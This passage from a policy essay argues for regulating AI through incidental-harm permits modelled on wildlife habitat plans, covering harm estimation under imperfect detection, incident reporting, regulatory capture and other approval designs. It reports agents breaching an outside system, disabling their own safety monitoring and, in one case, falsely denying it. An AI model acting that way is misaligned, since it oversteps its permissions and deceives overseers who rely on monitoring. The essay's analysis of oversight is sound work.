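With g at 0.3, if there were nine deaths, the crew would miss them all about 4% of the time (0.7⁹ ≈ 0.04). If there were eight, it would miss them all about 6% of the time. So if the crew finds nothing, we can rule out nine or more deaths by the usual 5% standard, but not eight.

Imperfect detection matters for permits with low limits. Buckeye Wind's plan allowed for 5.2 bat deaths a year. If the turbines killed five bats and the crew had a 0.3 probability of detecting each one, the crew would have a 17% chance of finding none. A single year without a carcass would therefore be weak evidence that the company had kept to its estimate. Five such years would be stronger evidence, because the upper bound of eight deaths would apply to the whole period, and the operator could rule out an average of more than 1.6 deaths a year.

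The calculation can also discourage careless searching. If a regulator counted only the bodies found, a company would look better the less it searched. If the regulator instead used the highest number of deaths that the search couldn't rule out, a poor search would count against the company:

| Detection probability | Most deaths not ruled out when the crew finds none |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 28 |
| 0.3 | 8 |
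| 0.8 | 1 |

### Checking the assistant's declaration

Suppose the assistant's developer has declared 2,000 dangerous replies a week and must check that figure. Having a second model read all 1 billion conversations at 2 cents each would cost $20 million a week. Reading a random 1% would cost $200,000. If the second model recognises 80% of dangerous replies, the overall detection probability is 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.008, and the check should find about 16 dangerous replies a week if the declared figure is right.

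One week it finds 24. Dividing by 0.008 gives an estimate of 3,000 dangerous replies, half as many again as the developer declared.

The excess could still be due to chance. If the true figure were 2,000, the check would find 24 or more in about 3.7% of weeks, or about twice a year on average. The 95% interval around the estimate runs from about 1,900 to 4,500, so it just includes the declared figure.

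The developer should therefore keep counting before it concludes that the declaration was wrong. Suppose the check found 96 dangerous replies over four weeks, when the declaration implied 64. If the declaration were correct, a count that high would occur by chance only about once in 9,000 times. The interval would narrow to roughly 2,400 to 3,700 a week. If the developer had followed the golden eagle rule and declared 2,700, its figure would still be within that range, because the margin was meant to cover this kind of error.

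False alarms could also explain the excess. The check covers 10 million conversations a week, so if the second model wrongly flagged only one in a million, it would produce ten false cases a week. People would have to confirm each flagged reply before it counted.

The 80% figure is also uncertain. The developer could test it by planting known dangerous replies among the ordinary ones, much as wind farms test their crews. If the second model found 80 of 100 planted replies, its true detection rate could be between about 71% and 87%. The planted replies would also cover only the kinds of danger somebody had already thought of, and the model would probably do worse on new kinds.

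A 1% sample is much too small for rarer and more serious harms. If the developer checked 1% of the assistant's computer tasks in the same way and found no break-ins, up to about 370 break-ins a week could have gone unnoticed. If it checked every task, with the same 80% chance of catching each break-in, finding none would rule out more than one break-in a week. The permit should therefore require a detection probability suited to each harm, and the developer could decide how to achieve it.

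An AI developer can find out whether mitigation works more easily than a forester can, because it can create its own comparison group. Companies often release changes gradually. If half the users, chosen at random, got the second-model safeguard a month before the others, news events and holidays during that month would affect both groups. If the safeguard worked as well as the developer hoped, dangerous replies in the group that had it would fall from 1,000 a week to 400.

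Even that large effect would take time to show up in a 1% sample. In the first week, the check would find about eight dangerous replies in one group and three in the other, a gap that could easily be due to chance. After four weeks, it would find about 32 and 13, a gap that chance would rarely produce.

### Incident reports

No current law requires an AI developer to make this sort of estimate. California and the European Union instead require reports of individual incidents. In California, developers must report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The EU's AI Act requires reports "without undue delay", and the code of practice sets specific deadlines.

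| Where | What happened | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|
| California | An incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| California | Any other critical safety incident | 15 days |
| EU code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU code | A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's files | 5 days |
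| EU code | A death | 10 days |
| EU code | Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

A company that follows the European code must also send updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

The Californian definition is narrow. It covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and deaths or injuries that result from losing control of a model or from unauthorised access to its files. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside tests and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. It would not cover most cases in which a model gives dangerous advice to people in crisis.

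The European definition is broader, because a single death can be enough. If the assistant's dangerous replies led to 1,040 deaths a year, as in the earlier example, and the developer learned of them all, it would have to report about 20 deaths a week. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* lists how to sort incident reports among the choices California has to make in implementing its law, and that many reports would make sorting much harder. Officials would probably learn more from an estimated total and a sample of investigated cases than from a thousand separate reports.

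Both sets of deadlines start when the company learns of the incident, so a company that never investigates what happened to its users will have few reports to file and will not miss a deadline. An incidental-harm permit could fill this gap by requiring the developer to monitor for harm, with a specified probability of detecting it, and to report what it finds.

The public will also see less than it does under a wildlife permit, whose application anyone can read. California exempts AI incident reports from its public records law, though from 2027 its Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary that doesn't identify the companies.

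### OpenAI's published cases

By October 16, 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026).

The cases show what kinds of misbehaviour occur, but not how often, because that depends on how many tasks the agents performed and how many incidents OpenAI missed. If OpenAI published every incident it found, the true total was about 24 if its monitoring caught 80% of incidents, and about 190 if it caught 10%. The cluster in May and June could mean that the agents behaved worse then, or that OpenAI searched those months more thoroughly. Anthropic's account of its own break-ins was more useful because it included the number of test runs the company had examined.

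Disclosure can also come late. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of the breach until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister described the direct effects as minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

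A delay like this can come from slow detection, slow disclosure or both, and a reporting deadline shortens only the time between discovery and disclosure. California's rule might not have applied in this case, since a minor breach that injures nobody is unlikely to meet its definition. Reports under the European code go to European officials. Neither scheme requires the developer to notify the owner of the system its agent entered, although the owner is best placed to limit the damage. A permit for the assistant could require the developer to notify the owner within a day or two of discovering a break-in.

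On October 20, OpenAI described two recent cases in which its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied having done so. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that the company thought the behavior might be "benign" over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation.

Whatever the cause, such behaviour makes estimates of total harm unreliable. The carcass calculation assumes that every carcass is equally likely to be found, but an agent, unlike a dead bat, can interfere with the search. Suppose the assistant's monitoring normally catches 80% of break-ins, but only 20% when an agent has weakened it. If 100 break-ins happened under weakened monitoring, the developer would find 20, divide by 0.8 and report 25.

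California's rule on deceptive models seems written for cases like these, but the company first has to decide whether the behaviour shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A company that thought its agent had merely been too persistent could conclude it had nothing to report.

A permit could avoid depending on that judgement by requiring the developer to report any loss of monitoring, whatever the agent's reasons. The developer would also have to keep the monitoring software and its logs where the assistant could not change them. If monitoring still failed, the regulator could treat the affected tasks like unsearched ground, which would raise the number of break-ins that the developer couldn't rule out. The developer could lower that number only by reviewing those tasks or restoring the monitoring.

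## Regulatory capture

A regulator could receive an accurate count of the assistant's dangerous replies and still do nothing. It might lack the staff to act, the president might have told it not to, or the industry might have won it over, which is called regulatory capture.

George Stigler gave the idea its modern form in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), where he argued that industries usually acquire their own regulation and that governments design and run it mainly for the industry's benefit. A company gains a great deal from a favourable rule and will spend money to get it, while each member of the public loses too little to organise against it. Stigler thought companies mainly want a few things from the state, including protection from competitors. A captured AI regulator might therefore be too strict rather than too lenient. An established developer could welcome expensive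 tests and large financial guarantees because newcomers couldn't afford them.

Nearly every regulation benefits some company, so capture is easy to allege. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss set a stricter test. Anyone who alleges capture should show that

1. the public interest required a particular policy, stated clearly enough for others to dispute it;
2. the actual policy moved away from that and towards what the industry wanted;
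3. the industry intended this shift and did something that could plausibly have caused it.

Carpenter and Moss distinguish strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than it would be with no regulation, from weak capture, which makes regulation less useful but still worth having.

Suppose the regulator raises the assistant's limit from 2 dangerous replies per million conversations to 5 after the developer lobbies for the change for six months. If new research had shown that people in crisis get much worse advice elsewhere, the higher limit might still be good for the public, and the lobbying would not prove capture.

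Several other causes can produce the same lenient decision:

| Cause | What happens | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Underfunding | Officials have too little time to check | They neglect weak and powerful companies alike |
| Unequal bargaining | The company's lawyers and experts outmatch the officials | Terms are worse when nobody else is in the room |
| Political direction | Elected leaders order leniency | Policy changes when the government does |
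| Capture | The industry steers the regulator | Policy shifts after industry pressure and against the regulator's own evidence |

These causes can overlap. An industry that lobbies to cut a regulator's budget is using underfunding as a means of capture.

### Who shapes a habitat plan

The Endangered Species Act makes part of the test easier by stating the intended public benefit, the survival and recovery of listed species. It is harder to show that the industry moved the agencies away from that goal.

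Applicants have a lot of influence. They write the plan, decide who else takes part, and hire the consultants who supply most of the biology. Government scientists, who are often overstretched, then review the consultants' work. Camacho's *Can Regulation Evolve?*, which has the fullest evidence on the results, cites a University of Michigan survey in which applicants took at least a moderate part in 91% of plans before the public comment period. Independent scientists did so in 28%, and in 51% no environmental group did. In a related survey of 45 plans, public participation led to significant changes in only three.

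Private applicants shared control least. Another study Camacho cites found that seven of 13 private plans involved only the applicant and the agencies, compared with three of 18 public ones. One official said the Fish and Wildlife Service expected its staff to keep the customer satisfied, and that the applicant was the only customer.

Camacho thinks that capture is hard to establish from evidence like this, but that one-to-one negotiation created opportunities for it that a strict ban on take did not. The agencies chose this arrangement themselves. Some of the scholars he cites attribute it to Interior Secretary Bruce Babbitt, who wanted more landowners to apply for permits, and one thinks Babbitt was trying to head off attempts to weaken the Act. If so, the arrangement was a political strategy, even though it suited developers.

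Negotiation isn't evidence of capture either. Owen (2023), in *The Negotiable Implementation of Environmental Law*, used interviews with practitioners to dispute the common view that officials negotiate only over how far a company may depart from the law. Often the law sets no fixed standard, and the negotiation settles what compliance means, as with the duty to mitigate "to the maximum extent practicable."

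Owen is less happy with how agencies negotiate. They seldom write down what is open to negotiation or how they settled similar cases, and many of their staff have had little training in negotiation. A large company can hire lawyers who know the unwritten rules, but a small company or a poor neighbourhood usually can't. This unequal bargaining can produce weak permits even when every official is trying to protect the species.

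Low refusal rates are just as ambiguous. The best figures come from a related procedure called consultation, in which the wildlife agencies review federal projects. In *Data Contradict Common Perceptions About a Controversial Provision of the US Endangered Species Act* (2015), Jacob Malcom and Ya-Wei Li examined 88,290 consultations that the Fish and Wildlife Service recorded between 2008 and 2015. They found no project that had been stopped or extensively altered because the Service concluded it would jeopardise a species or ruin its critical habitat.

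An agency that always gave in would produce that result, but so would one that got developers to change harmful projects before it made a formal finding. Habitat plans raise the same difficulty, because applicants usually discuss them with the Service before submitting them. Researchers would have to compare the first draft of each plan with the final permit to see which side had made concessions. An AI regulator could make this comparison possible by keeping every draft.

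The shortage of enforcement described earlier suggests a weak agency more than a captured one. Taylor attributes it to tight budgets, too few staff, and political pressure, since enforcement on private land is controversial. In Washington State, one official oversaw 11 plans covering nearly 2.2 million acres, among other duties. Industry may have contributed to the political pressure, but nobody has shown that it arranged the shortage of staff.

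Industry's intentions are much clearer in disputes over which species the government protects. Taylor, who used to represent a conservation bank with a stake in the matter, describes how oil and gas companies used lobbying, lawsuits and some misinformation to fight protection for the lesser prairie-chicken, a grouse that lives above large oil and gas reserves. They have defeated its listing twice. The second time, in 2025, the Service asked a court to cancel the listing it had made under the previous president. The timing suggests that the change of president mattered most. Calling this capture would require evidence that the industry also shaped the new administration's position.

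### Pacific Lumber

Pacific Lumber's forest plan is a better test, because participants documented the pressure. The company owned the Headwaters Forest, 7,500 acres that included the largest stand of ancient redwoods still in private hands. In 1996 it agreed in principle to sell the forest to the public in return for a large sum of money and an incidental take permit for logging its other 210,000 acres. Congress set aside $250 million, on condition that the whole deal was finished by March 1, 1999.

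*Saving the Headwaters Forest* (Hayes, 2000) is an account by the government's chief negotiator, who had a reason to present the outcome favourably. In his account, the terms became stricter as more people got involved. California's legislature demanded wider unlogged strips along salmon streams before it would contribute to the purchase price. The federal agencies then received more than 18,000 public comments, most of which asked for more protection, and their scientists tightened the plan again.

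The company had refinanced its debts in summer 1998, reportedly after assuring bondholders that the draft terms would hold. In January it asked for a guaranteed minimum timber harvest each year, whatever the plan said. When officials refused, it lobbied Congress and the White House, and the chief executive of its parent company telephoned the president on Air Force One. The administration still refused. The company's board rejected the deal on February 26, and newspapers reported that it was dead. After the parent company's shares fell by about 20% in a day, the company accepted, and officials recorded the sale four minutes before the midnight deadline.

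The company did get some written assurances in the final days. Government scientists wrote that the plan would allow more logging than California's forestry department had estimated, and officials promised to apply only the Endangered Species Act's standards when they adjusted the plan's terms. Hayes calls this a clarification, though a critic could call it a concession to a company that knew the government's money was about to expire. But the protections stayed in the plan, so the federal approval looks like an attempt at capture that mostly failed.

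The evidence is more troubling for the years after the company got its permit. PEER's *Governor Intervenes for Pacific Lumber*, a press release from a group that represents public employees, describes a January 2000 meeting where Pacific Lumber complained that California was taking too long to approve its individual logging plans. State biologists blamed the delays on inaccurate information in those plans, including failures to mention protected animals. According to PEER, a senior aide to Governor Gray Davis told the state's staff to "bend over backwards" to approve the plans. The Berkeley Daily Planet (2001) reported that in the first half of 2001 the timber industry paid lobbyists more than $348,000 and gave state officeholders more than $155,000, including $17,000 to Davis.

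If PEER's account is right, a company pressed a governor's office to overrule biologists who were trying to apply the plan, and the office agreed. That would nearly meet Carpenter and Moss's test. But PEER relied on unnamed participants, and its press release doesn't show that staff then approved plans they would otherwise have rejected.

A company can also influence a regulator by deceiving it. The local district attorney sued Pacific Lumber, alleging that it had submitted false data on landslides during the state's review. According to Environmental Law Reporter's *People ex rel. Gallegos v. Pacific Lumber Co* (2008), an appeals court upheld the dismissal of the case because the law protected the company's statements to the agencies, whether or not they were true. In a separate suit in 2007, a former director of the state forestry department alleged that the computer model behind the logging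 plan had been deliberately designed to exaggerate how fast trees grow back, according to the California Planning & Development Report. An agency deceived in this way would not be captured in the usual sense, since its officials would still be trying to serve the public, but the company would benefit just as much.

In *Environmental Protection and Information Center v. California Department of Forestry* (2008), the Supreme Court of California overturned the state's approval of the company's master logging plan and state take permit. One reason, according to the Environmental Law Reporter, was that there was no single plan that everyone had agreed on. That finding suggests haste and confusion more than capture. The deadline Congress had set to save the forest may have damaged the state's review as much as the company's lobbying did.

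### Influence over AI policy

An AI regulator would start out more dependent on the industry than the wildlife agencies are. A biologist can count murrelets from a public road, but outsiders need the developer's permission to test an unreleased model. Many of the people who understand frontier models work for the developers, which pay far more than a government can. Testing also takes a lot of computing power. Showing that one version of the assistant rarely breaks into outside systems would take 30 million trial tasks, and at 50 cents each, that single test would cost $15 million. A regulator without that money would have to let the developer run the test and accept the results.

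Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). The experts worried mainly that capture would lead to weak regulation, no regulation, or rules that favoured some goals over others. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, in which companies steer what policymakers discuss. Thirteen mentioned ordinary advocacy, ten the industry's influence over academic research, and nine its control of information. The interviews identify forms of influence to investigate, but can't establish how often they change policy.

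Companies have since spent much more on politics. For 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed about $3 million in federal lobbying, and Meta disclosed about $26 million. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes state-by-state AI regulation, said it had raised $125 million in 2025. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Stigler would be suspicious of both sides, since strict rules can also protect a company that already complies with them.

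New York's law on frontier models is one of the clearer cases of policy moving in the industry's direction. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Technology companies lobbied Governor Kathy Hochul to weaken it. She signed it in December, after legislators agreed to cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million and bring the text closer to California's law. By then, Leading the Future had chosen one of the bill's sponsors, Alex Bores, as its first electoral target.

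The industry clearly meant to change the policy and acted to do so, and the policy did shift. It is less clear that the shift was against the public interest, because companies can comply more easily with two similar laws than with two different ones, and Hochul may have wanted similar laws anyway. If it was capture, it was the weak kind, since New York still has a law it didn't have before. The industry has also lost important votes. Several large technology companies lobbied for a ten-year ban on state AI laws, and in July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to drop it.

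Anthropic's draft federal bill, with its threshold of 50 deaths, is another attempt to influence policy. It is not yet capture, because Congress has not adopted it and policy has not changed. Congress often uses text written by interested parties, partly because they know the subject. If it adopts this draft, the public will need to know which passages Anthropic wrote and whether anyone without a financial interest checked them.

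Claims of capture in AI policy are hard to settle because no federal law defines what the public should get. Under the Endangered Species Act, a critic can compare a permit with the species' chances of recovery. If Congress created an incidental-harm permit with a published harm ceiling, critics could likewise compare an AI system's harms with that ceiling. A regulator that let the system exceed it would at least have to explain why.

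### A voluntary review or a licence

The federal government's voluntary review of frontier models raises a different worry, that politicians will use it to control companies. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the review is voluntary in name only. The think tank is liberal and often criticizes President Trump, but its case rests largely on a public sequence of events.

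On June 12, 2026, ten days after Trump signed the executive order that created the review, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public access. Two weeks later OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners and said it was limiting the release at the government's request. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. The Center concludes that OpenAI had seen what happened to Anthropic and understood that it needed approval.

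The administration responds by citing the order's clause against mandatory licensing. It is right about the law, and OpenAI did describe the government's step as a request. But the order came before the export controls, so it isn't evidence of how companies understood later requests. A developer that believes the government may pull its product from the market has good reason to wait for permission, even if no law requires it.

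The Center concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same. It objects mainly to unchecked power used in secret. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* reported that it was unclear which "trusted partners" would get early access to new models. The Center points out that the administration could give a model to the Republican National Committee before an election and withhold it from the Democrats. The administration could also hold back one company's model while approving one from a competitor in which the president's family had invested.

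The Center doesn't show that either has happened, and neither would be capture unless a company had brought it about. If a developer lobbied officials to delay a rival's model, that would be the protection from competition Stigler described. Since the administration won't publish the framework, outsiders have no standard for judging a suspicious delay. A company in the voluntary review also has nothing like a wildlife applicant's entitlement to approval.

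The Center wants Congress to give the president a clear but temporary power to restrict a model, subject to mandatory disclosure, judicial review and possibly a congressional override. These limits would protect developers from a hostile government, but the public needs other safeguards against a government that is too friendly to developers.

### Citizen suits

The Endangered Species Act lets private groups sue when officials won't enforce it. Sinden argues in *In Defense of Absolutes* (2005) that the Act's strict standards help people who care about wildlife but have little political power, because a credible threat to stop a project in court gives them influence over negotiations. Such suits sometimes succeed. In a 2015 case brought by conservation groups, a court ruled that the agencies had acted arbitrarily in giving a timber company 50-year permits covering spotted owls and salmon (U.S.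 Fish and Wildlife Service, *Habitat Conservation Plans Under the Endangered Species Act*, a digest of court cases).

Courts review few permits. By 2006 there were more than 450 habitat plans, but courts had issued only seven reported rulings on plan approvals. They overturned four of the approvals they considered, which suggests that other flawed plans went unchallenged. Under the agencies' model agreement, outsiders also can't enforce a plan's terms. An AI law could let any affected person sue over a breach of the permit, as well as over the decision to grant it.

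Congress should also decide what happens to a developer that misleads the regulator. Knowingly lying to a federal agency is already a crime, but only the government can prosecute it, and a captured regulator would be unlikely to ask for a prosecution. If private plaintiffs could get a permit cancelled by proving that the developer falsified its test results, developers would have more reason to report them honestly.

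### Published applications

People can't challenge a permit they know nothing about. Public comments helped change the plan in the Pacific Lumber case, but comments usually come too late to matter. Officials may also withhold important information. In *Gerber v. Norton*, the case about the endangered squirrel, the court rebuked the Service for not releasing a map of the mitigation site.

An AI regulator could publish the first draft of each application and a list of its meetings with the developer. For the assistant, the public would see the declared number of dangerous replies, the number of test conversations the developer ran, and what the graders counted as dangerous. Instructions for defeating the safeguards would have to stay secret. Developers would ask to withhold much more, as Anthropic did when it redacted METR's evidence on AI research, so someone other than the developer should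 decide what stays secret.

Publishing an application does little good if nobody has the time or skill to read it. The few groups that could analyse it might depend on AI companies for money or access to models.

### Independent scientific review

Dennis Murphy and Paul Weiland argued for outside review of the wildlife agencies' science in *Independent Scientific Review under the Endangered Species Act* (2019). In a database of 274 habitat plans approved before 1999, which Camacho cites, fewer than 8% went through independent peer review at any stage. The agencies seem to have learned more when applicants opened the process to the public. In one survey, 94% of Fish and Wildlife Service officials said public participation had improved the information available.

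Officials can also commission a good review and ignore it. *Logging in California* (Lippe and Bailey, 2001) describes a panel of scientists that the state appointed to examine its logging rules. In 1999 the panel unanimously concluded that the rules did not deal adequately with the combined damage from many logging operations. The state forestry board did not correct most of the weaknesses the panel identified. Lippe and Bailey had spent years opposing the board, but federal fisheries officials, who had found only nine of 51 rules on streams and fish adequate, made a similar complaint.

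The regulator should therefore have to answer each of the reviewers' objections in writing before it approves a model. It should also choose the reviewers itself and give them enough access and computing power to repeat the developer's main tests. So many AI researchers have worked for the leading companies or taken their money that excluding all of them would leave too few experts. A panel could include some of them, provided it disclosed their interests and they were in the minority.

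### Fees paid into a common fund

An evaluator that a developer hires has a reason to please that developer, which might otherwise not hire it again. The regulator could instead charge every developer a fee, pay evaluators from the pooled fees, and assign the evaluators itself.

A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat supports this idea. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo and colleagues, studied several hundred industrial plants that had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. The auditors often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was above it. For a random group of plants, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people recheck some of their measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accuracy. Auditors under the new system were about 80%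 less likely to report falsely that a plant was within the limit, and the plants reduced their pollution.

Because the researchers introduced these changes together, the experiment can't show how much the common fund achieved on its own. It does suggest combining a fund with random checks. Rechecking the assistant would be fairly easy, since a second evaluator could grade the same conversations without seeing the first one's grades.

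When the industry is small, a regulator paid from a common fund may worry about losing any one developer. If four developers contribute equally, for example, each supplies a quarter of the regulator's budget. Congress could reduce this risk by fixing the fees in law and making up any shortfall. The fee should be due whether or not the regulator approves the model.

### A separate monitoring body

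Officials who approved a model may be reluctant to conclude that it is doing more harm than they expected, because that would mean admitting a mistake. A separate reviewing body would not have this motive, because it would not have approved the model.

Pacific Lumber's permit included a version of this. Hayes explains that the agencies distrusted the company's record, so they made it pay for an independent monitor for the life of the permit. The monitor had unrestricted access to the logging and reported any departure from the plan. The company also had to put up $2 million as security, and each tree cut in violation of the permit counted as a separate offence. But the monitor could only report violations, so enforcement still depended on officials being willing to act.

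The body monitoring the assistant could hold a copy of the logs, choose which conversations to sample and publish the results without asking the permitting office. If the number of dangerous replies exceeded the permit's trigger level, the terms would reopen automatically unless the regulator published its reasons for leaving them unchanged. Officials could still give in to the developer, but their decision and stated reasons would be public.

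The monitoring body could be captured too, particularly if its staff hoped to work for the developers later. A two-year ban on taking such jobs would help, though it would discourage some of the best applicants. Higher government salaries would make the ban easier to accept and cost little compared with the $15 million needed to test one version of the assistant for break-ins.

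## The permit compared with other ways of approving AI models

Under an incidental-harm permit, officials would decide whether the declared harm is under the ceiling and whether the developer could reasonably reduce it further. Most proposals for approving AI models borrow from other industries and would have officials or courts decide different questions.

| Design | Question to decide |
|---|---|
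| Medicine-style approval | Do the benefits outweigh the risks? |
| Safety case | Does a structured argument show that the system is acceptably safe? |
| Standards-based licence | Does the developer follow the required practices? |
| Liability with insurance | Who pays after the harm has happened? |
| Incidental-harm permit | Is the expected harm under the limit and as low as practicable? |

### Medicine-style approval

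In 1937 more than 100 Americans died after taking Elixir Sulfanilamide, a liquid medicine for strep throat. Its maker had tested its flavour, appearance and smell but not its toxicity, and it contained a poison used in antifreeze. The next year Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling a new drug. In 1962, after thalidomide had caused birth defects, mostly abroad, Congress also required companies to prove that a drug works. No drug is free of side effects, so the FDA weighs them against the benefits, and it accepts harm from chemotherapy that it would not accept from a headache pill.

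Salvador (2024), in *Certified Safe*, tells this history and describes a similar process for AI in detail. A developer would need permission to train any model using more than a set amount of computation. During training, a new agency would write the requirements for release, and the developer would plan an experiment to test each one. The developer would then run the experiments, and officials would repeat a sample of them. If the evidence for a requirement fell short, the agency could ask for more, or the developer could change the model or apply to release it for fewer uses. Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell, whom Salvador quotes, expect companies to test more under such a scheme because the regulator's standard for release would probably be higher than their own.

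The FDA's way of weighing benefits is hard to apply to AI. The agency judges a drug for a named disease, and a trial can compare patients who take it with patients who don't. People use the hypothetical assistant for almost anything. Officials would have to judge each main use separately, because if they added all its effects together, its help with spreadsheets could outweigh the harm it does to people in crisis. Salvador avoids this problem by asking developers to prove only safety. His plan is closer to the Federal Aviation Administration's certification of aircraft than to drug approval.

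FDA-style approval still has prominent supporters. *He Helped Create Modern AI* (Shibu, 2026) reported in October that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, wants such a system for AI. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concluded that American courts would probably allow one if Congress passed a new law, but that the ordinary procedures for writing regulations might be too slow for AI.

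### Safety cases

After a fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, Britain made offshore operators write safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is acceptably safe in a particular setting. The assistant's developer might claim that it will not do serious damage to outside computers while working for a user, and support this with three narrower claims:

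1. the assistant can open only the accounts and websites the user has named;
2. it can't alter the software that enforces this limit;
3. if both of these fail, monitoring will stop it before it does serious damage.

The developer would attach test results to each claim, and officials would look for the weakest claim. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) suggests requiring such an argument before a company trains a frontier model. Regulators could also decide later whether to allow its release. If the tests didn't show that the model and its safeguards were acceptably safe, regulators could demand more tests, safeguards or training.

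Unlike a permit, a safety case can deal with a harm that has never happened, but its argument can be well written and still wrong. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and had treated the work as a box-ticking exercise.

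More recent work has made AI safety cases more prominent but has not settled what they must contain. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that safety cases could serve different purposes depending on their scope, and that European guidance already requires companies to give their reasons for deploying a model. Those reasons are part of a safety case, but under Europe's code of practice the company judges its own argument before release.

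### Standards-based licences

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposed minimum practices for companies that develop frontier models. A developer would assess its model for dangerous abilities, let outside experts examine it, match the safeguards to the assessed risk, and respond to new information after release. A government could license deployment, and perhaps development, on condition that companies followed these practices. The paper presented licensing as one option among several and warned against stifling innovation.

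A licence of this kind regulates conduct, so a developer could follow every standard and still harm many people if the standards were poor or the model was unusually dangerous.

Much also depends on how detailed the standards are. A regulator could tell the assistant's developer to "assess the risk to people in crisis", or to run 1,000 specified test conversations and have two clinicians grade them. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) argue in *From Principles to Rules* that detailed rules are easier to enforce but go out of date quickly and encourage box-ticking. They recommend starting mostly with broad principles, supervising companies closely, and adding detail as officials learn. This approach assumes that officials who know too little to write good detailed rules can still recognise good practice when they see it.

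In 2026 the debate turned to who should write the standards and pay for checking compliance. In July Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body modelled on the industry-funded organisation that oversees American stockbrokers. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, developers would submit models up to 30 days before release, at first voluntarily and later as a condition of deploying them in the United States. The article compares industry funding to the credit ratings that issuers paid for before the 2008 financial crisis, and recommends using money from outside the industry to pay for writing the standards. It also warns that a certificate based on one round of tests doesn't work for a system that keeps changing.

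*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes instead that federal agencies define hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires, similar to the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle germs. Independent examiners would check the safeguards. The Senate negotiators have been arguing over the same issue. Stan reports that Amy Klobuchar wants any deal to require developers to work with government experts to test their models.

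### Liability with insurance

Under liability law, the company can release the assistant without anyone's approval but must pay if a court finds the company responsible for an injury. Requiring the company to carry insurance adds a check before release, because an insurer can refuse to cover a dangerous product or charge more for it.

The economist Steven Shavell argued in 1984 that liability has an advantage over regulation when companies understand the risks better than officials do. He gave regulation the advantage when a company couldn't pay for all the harm it might cause, or when victims would probably never sue successfully. All three conditions apply to AI developers, so neither approach is clearly better on its own.

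A House Democrat's draft bill from October 2026 would reduce the last of these problems. It aims to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. The bill would not help people whose losses exceeded the developer's assets and insurance.

### The assistant under each design

The assistant gives an estimated 2,000 dangerous replies a week to people in crisis. Each design would treat that figure differently.

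| Design | What the developer must show | Who has the burden of proof | If evidence is missing | What triggers withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine-style approval | Each main use does more good than harm | The developer | No release, or fewer approved uses | Evidence that a use does more harm than good |
| Safety case | A sound argument that its replies are acceptably safe | The developer | More tests or safeguards first | An event that disproves a key claim |
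| Standards-based licence | It ran the required tests and installed the required safeguards | The developer at first, then officials who allege a breach | No licence, if a standard requires that evidence | A serious breach of the standards |
| Liability with insurance | Nothing, except that it has cover | The injured person | The injured person loses | Usually nothing, unless the insurer cancels |
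| Incidental-harm permit | Harm under the ceiling, practicable safeguards and secured money | The developer | A higher declaration, or a small trial | Harm above the trigger that the developer doesn't correct, or expiry |

Under medicine-style approval, a regulator might accept all 2,000 dangerous replies. If most of the other 198,000 crisis conversations helped, the benefits would already outweigh the harm, and the developer could win approval without the $4,000-a-week automatic check that would stop 1,200 of the dangerous replies. A permit would require that check. But benefits don't count towards a permit, so a regulator would approve a useless product with few victims and could refuse one that saved many lives because it exceeded the ceiling.

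A standards-based licence could fail to catch dangerous replies in real use. Suppose the assistant passes a required test of 1,000 simulated conversations but gives 6,000 dangerous replies a week once deployed. The developer has broken no rule unless the standards also require it to measure real conversations and act on the results. A safety case would probably cover real use, but officials would still need to decide how many dangerous replies were acceptable, which would in effect set a harm ceiling.

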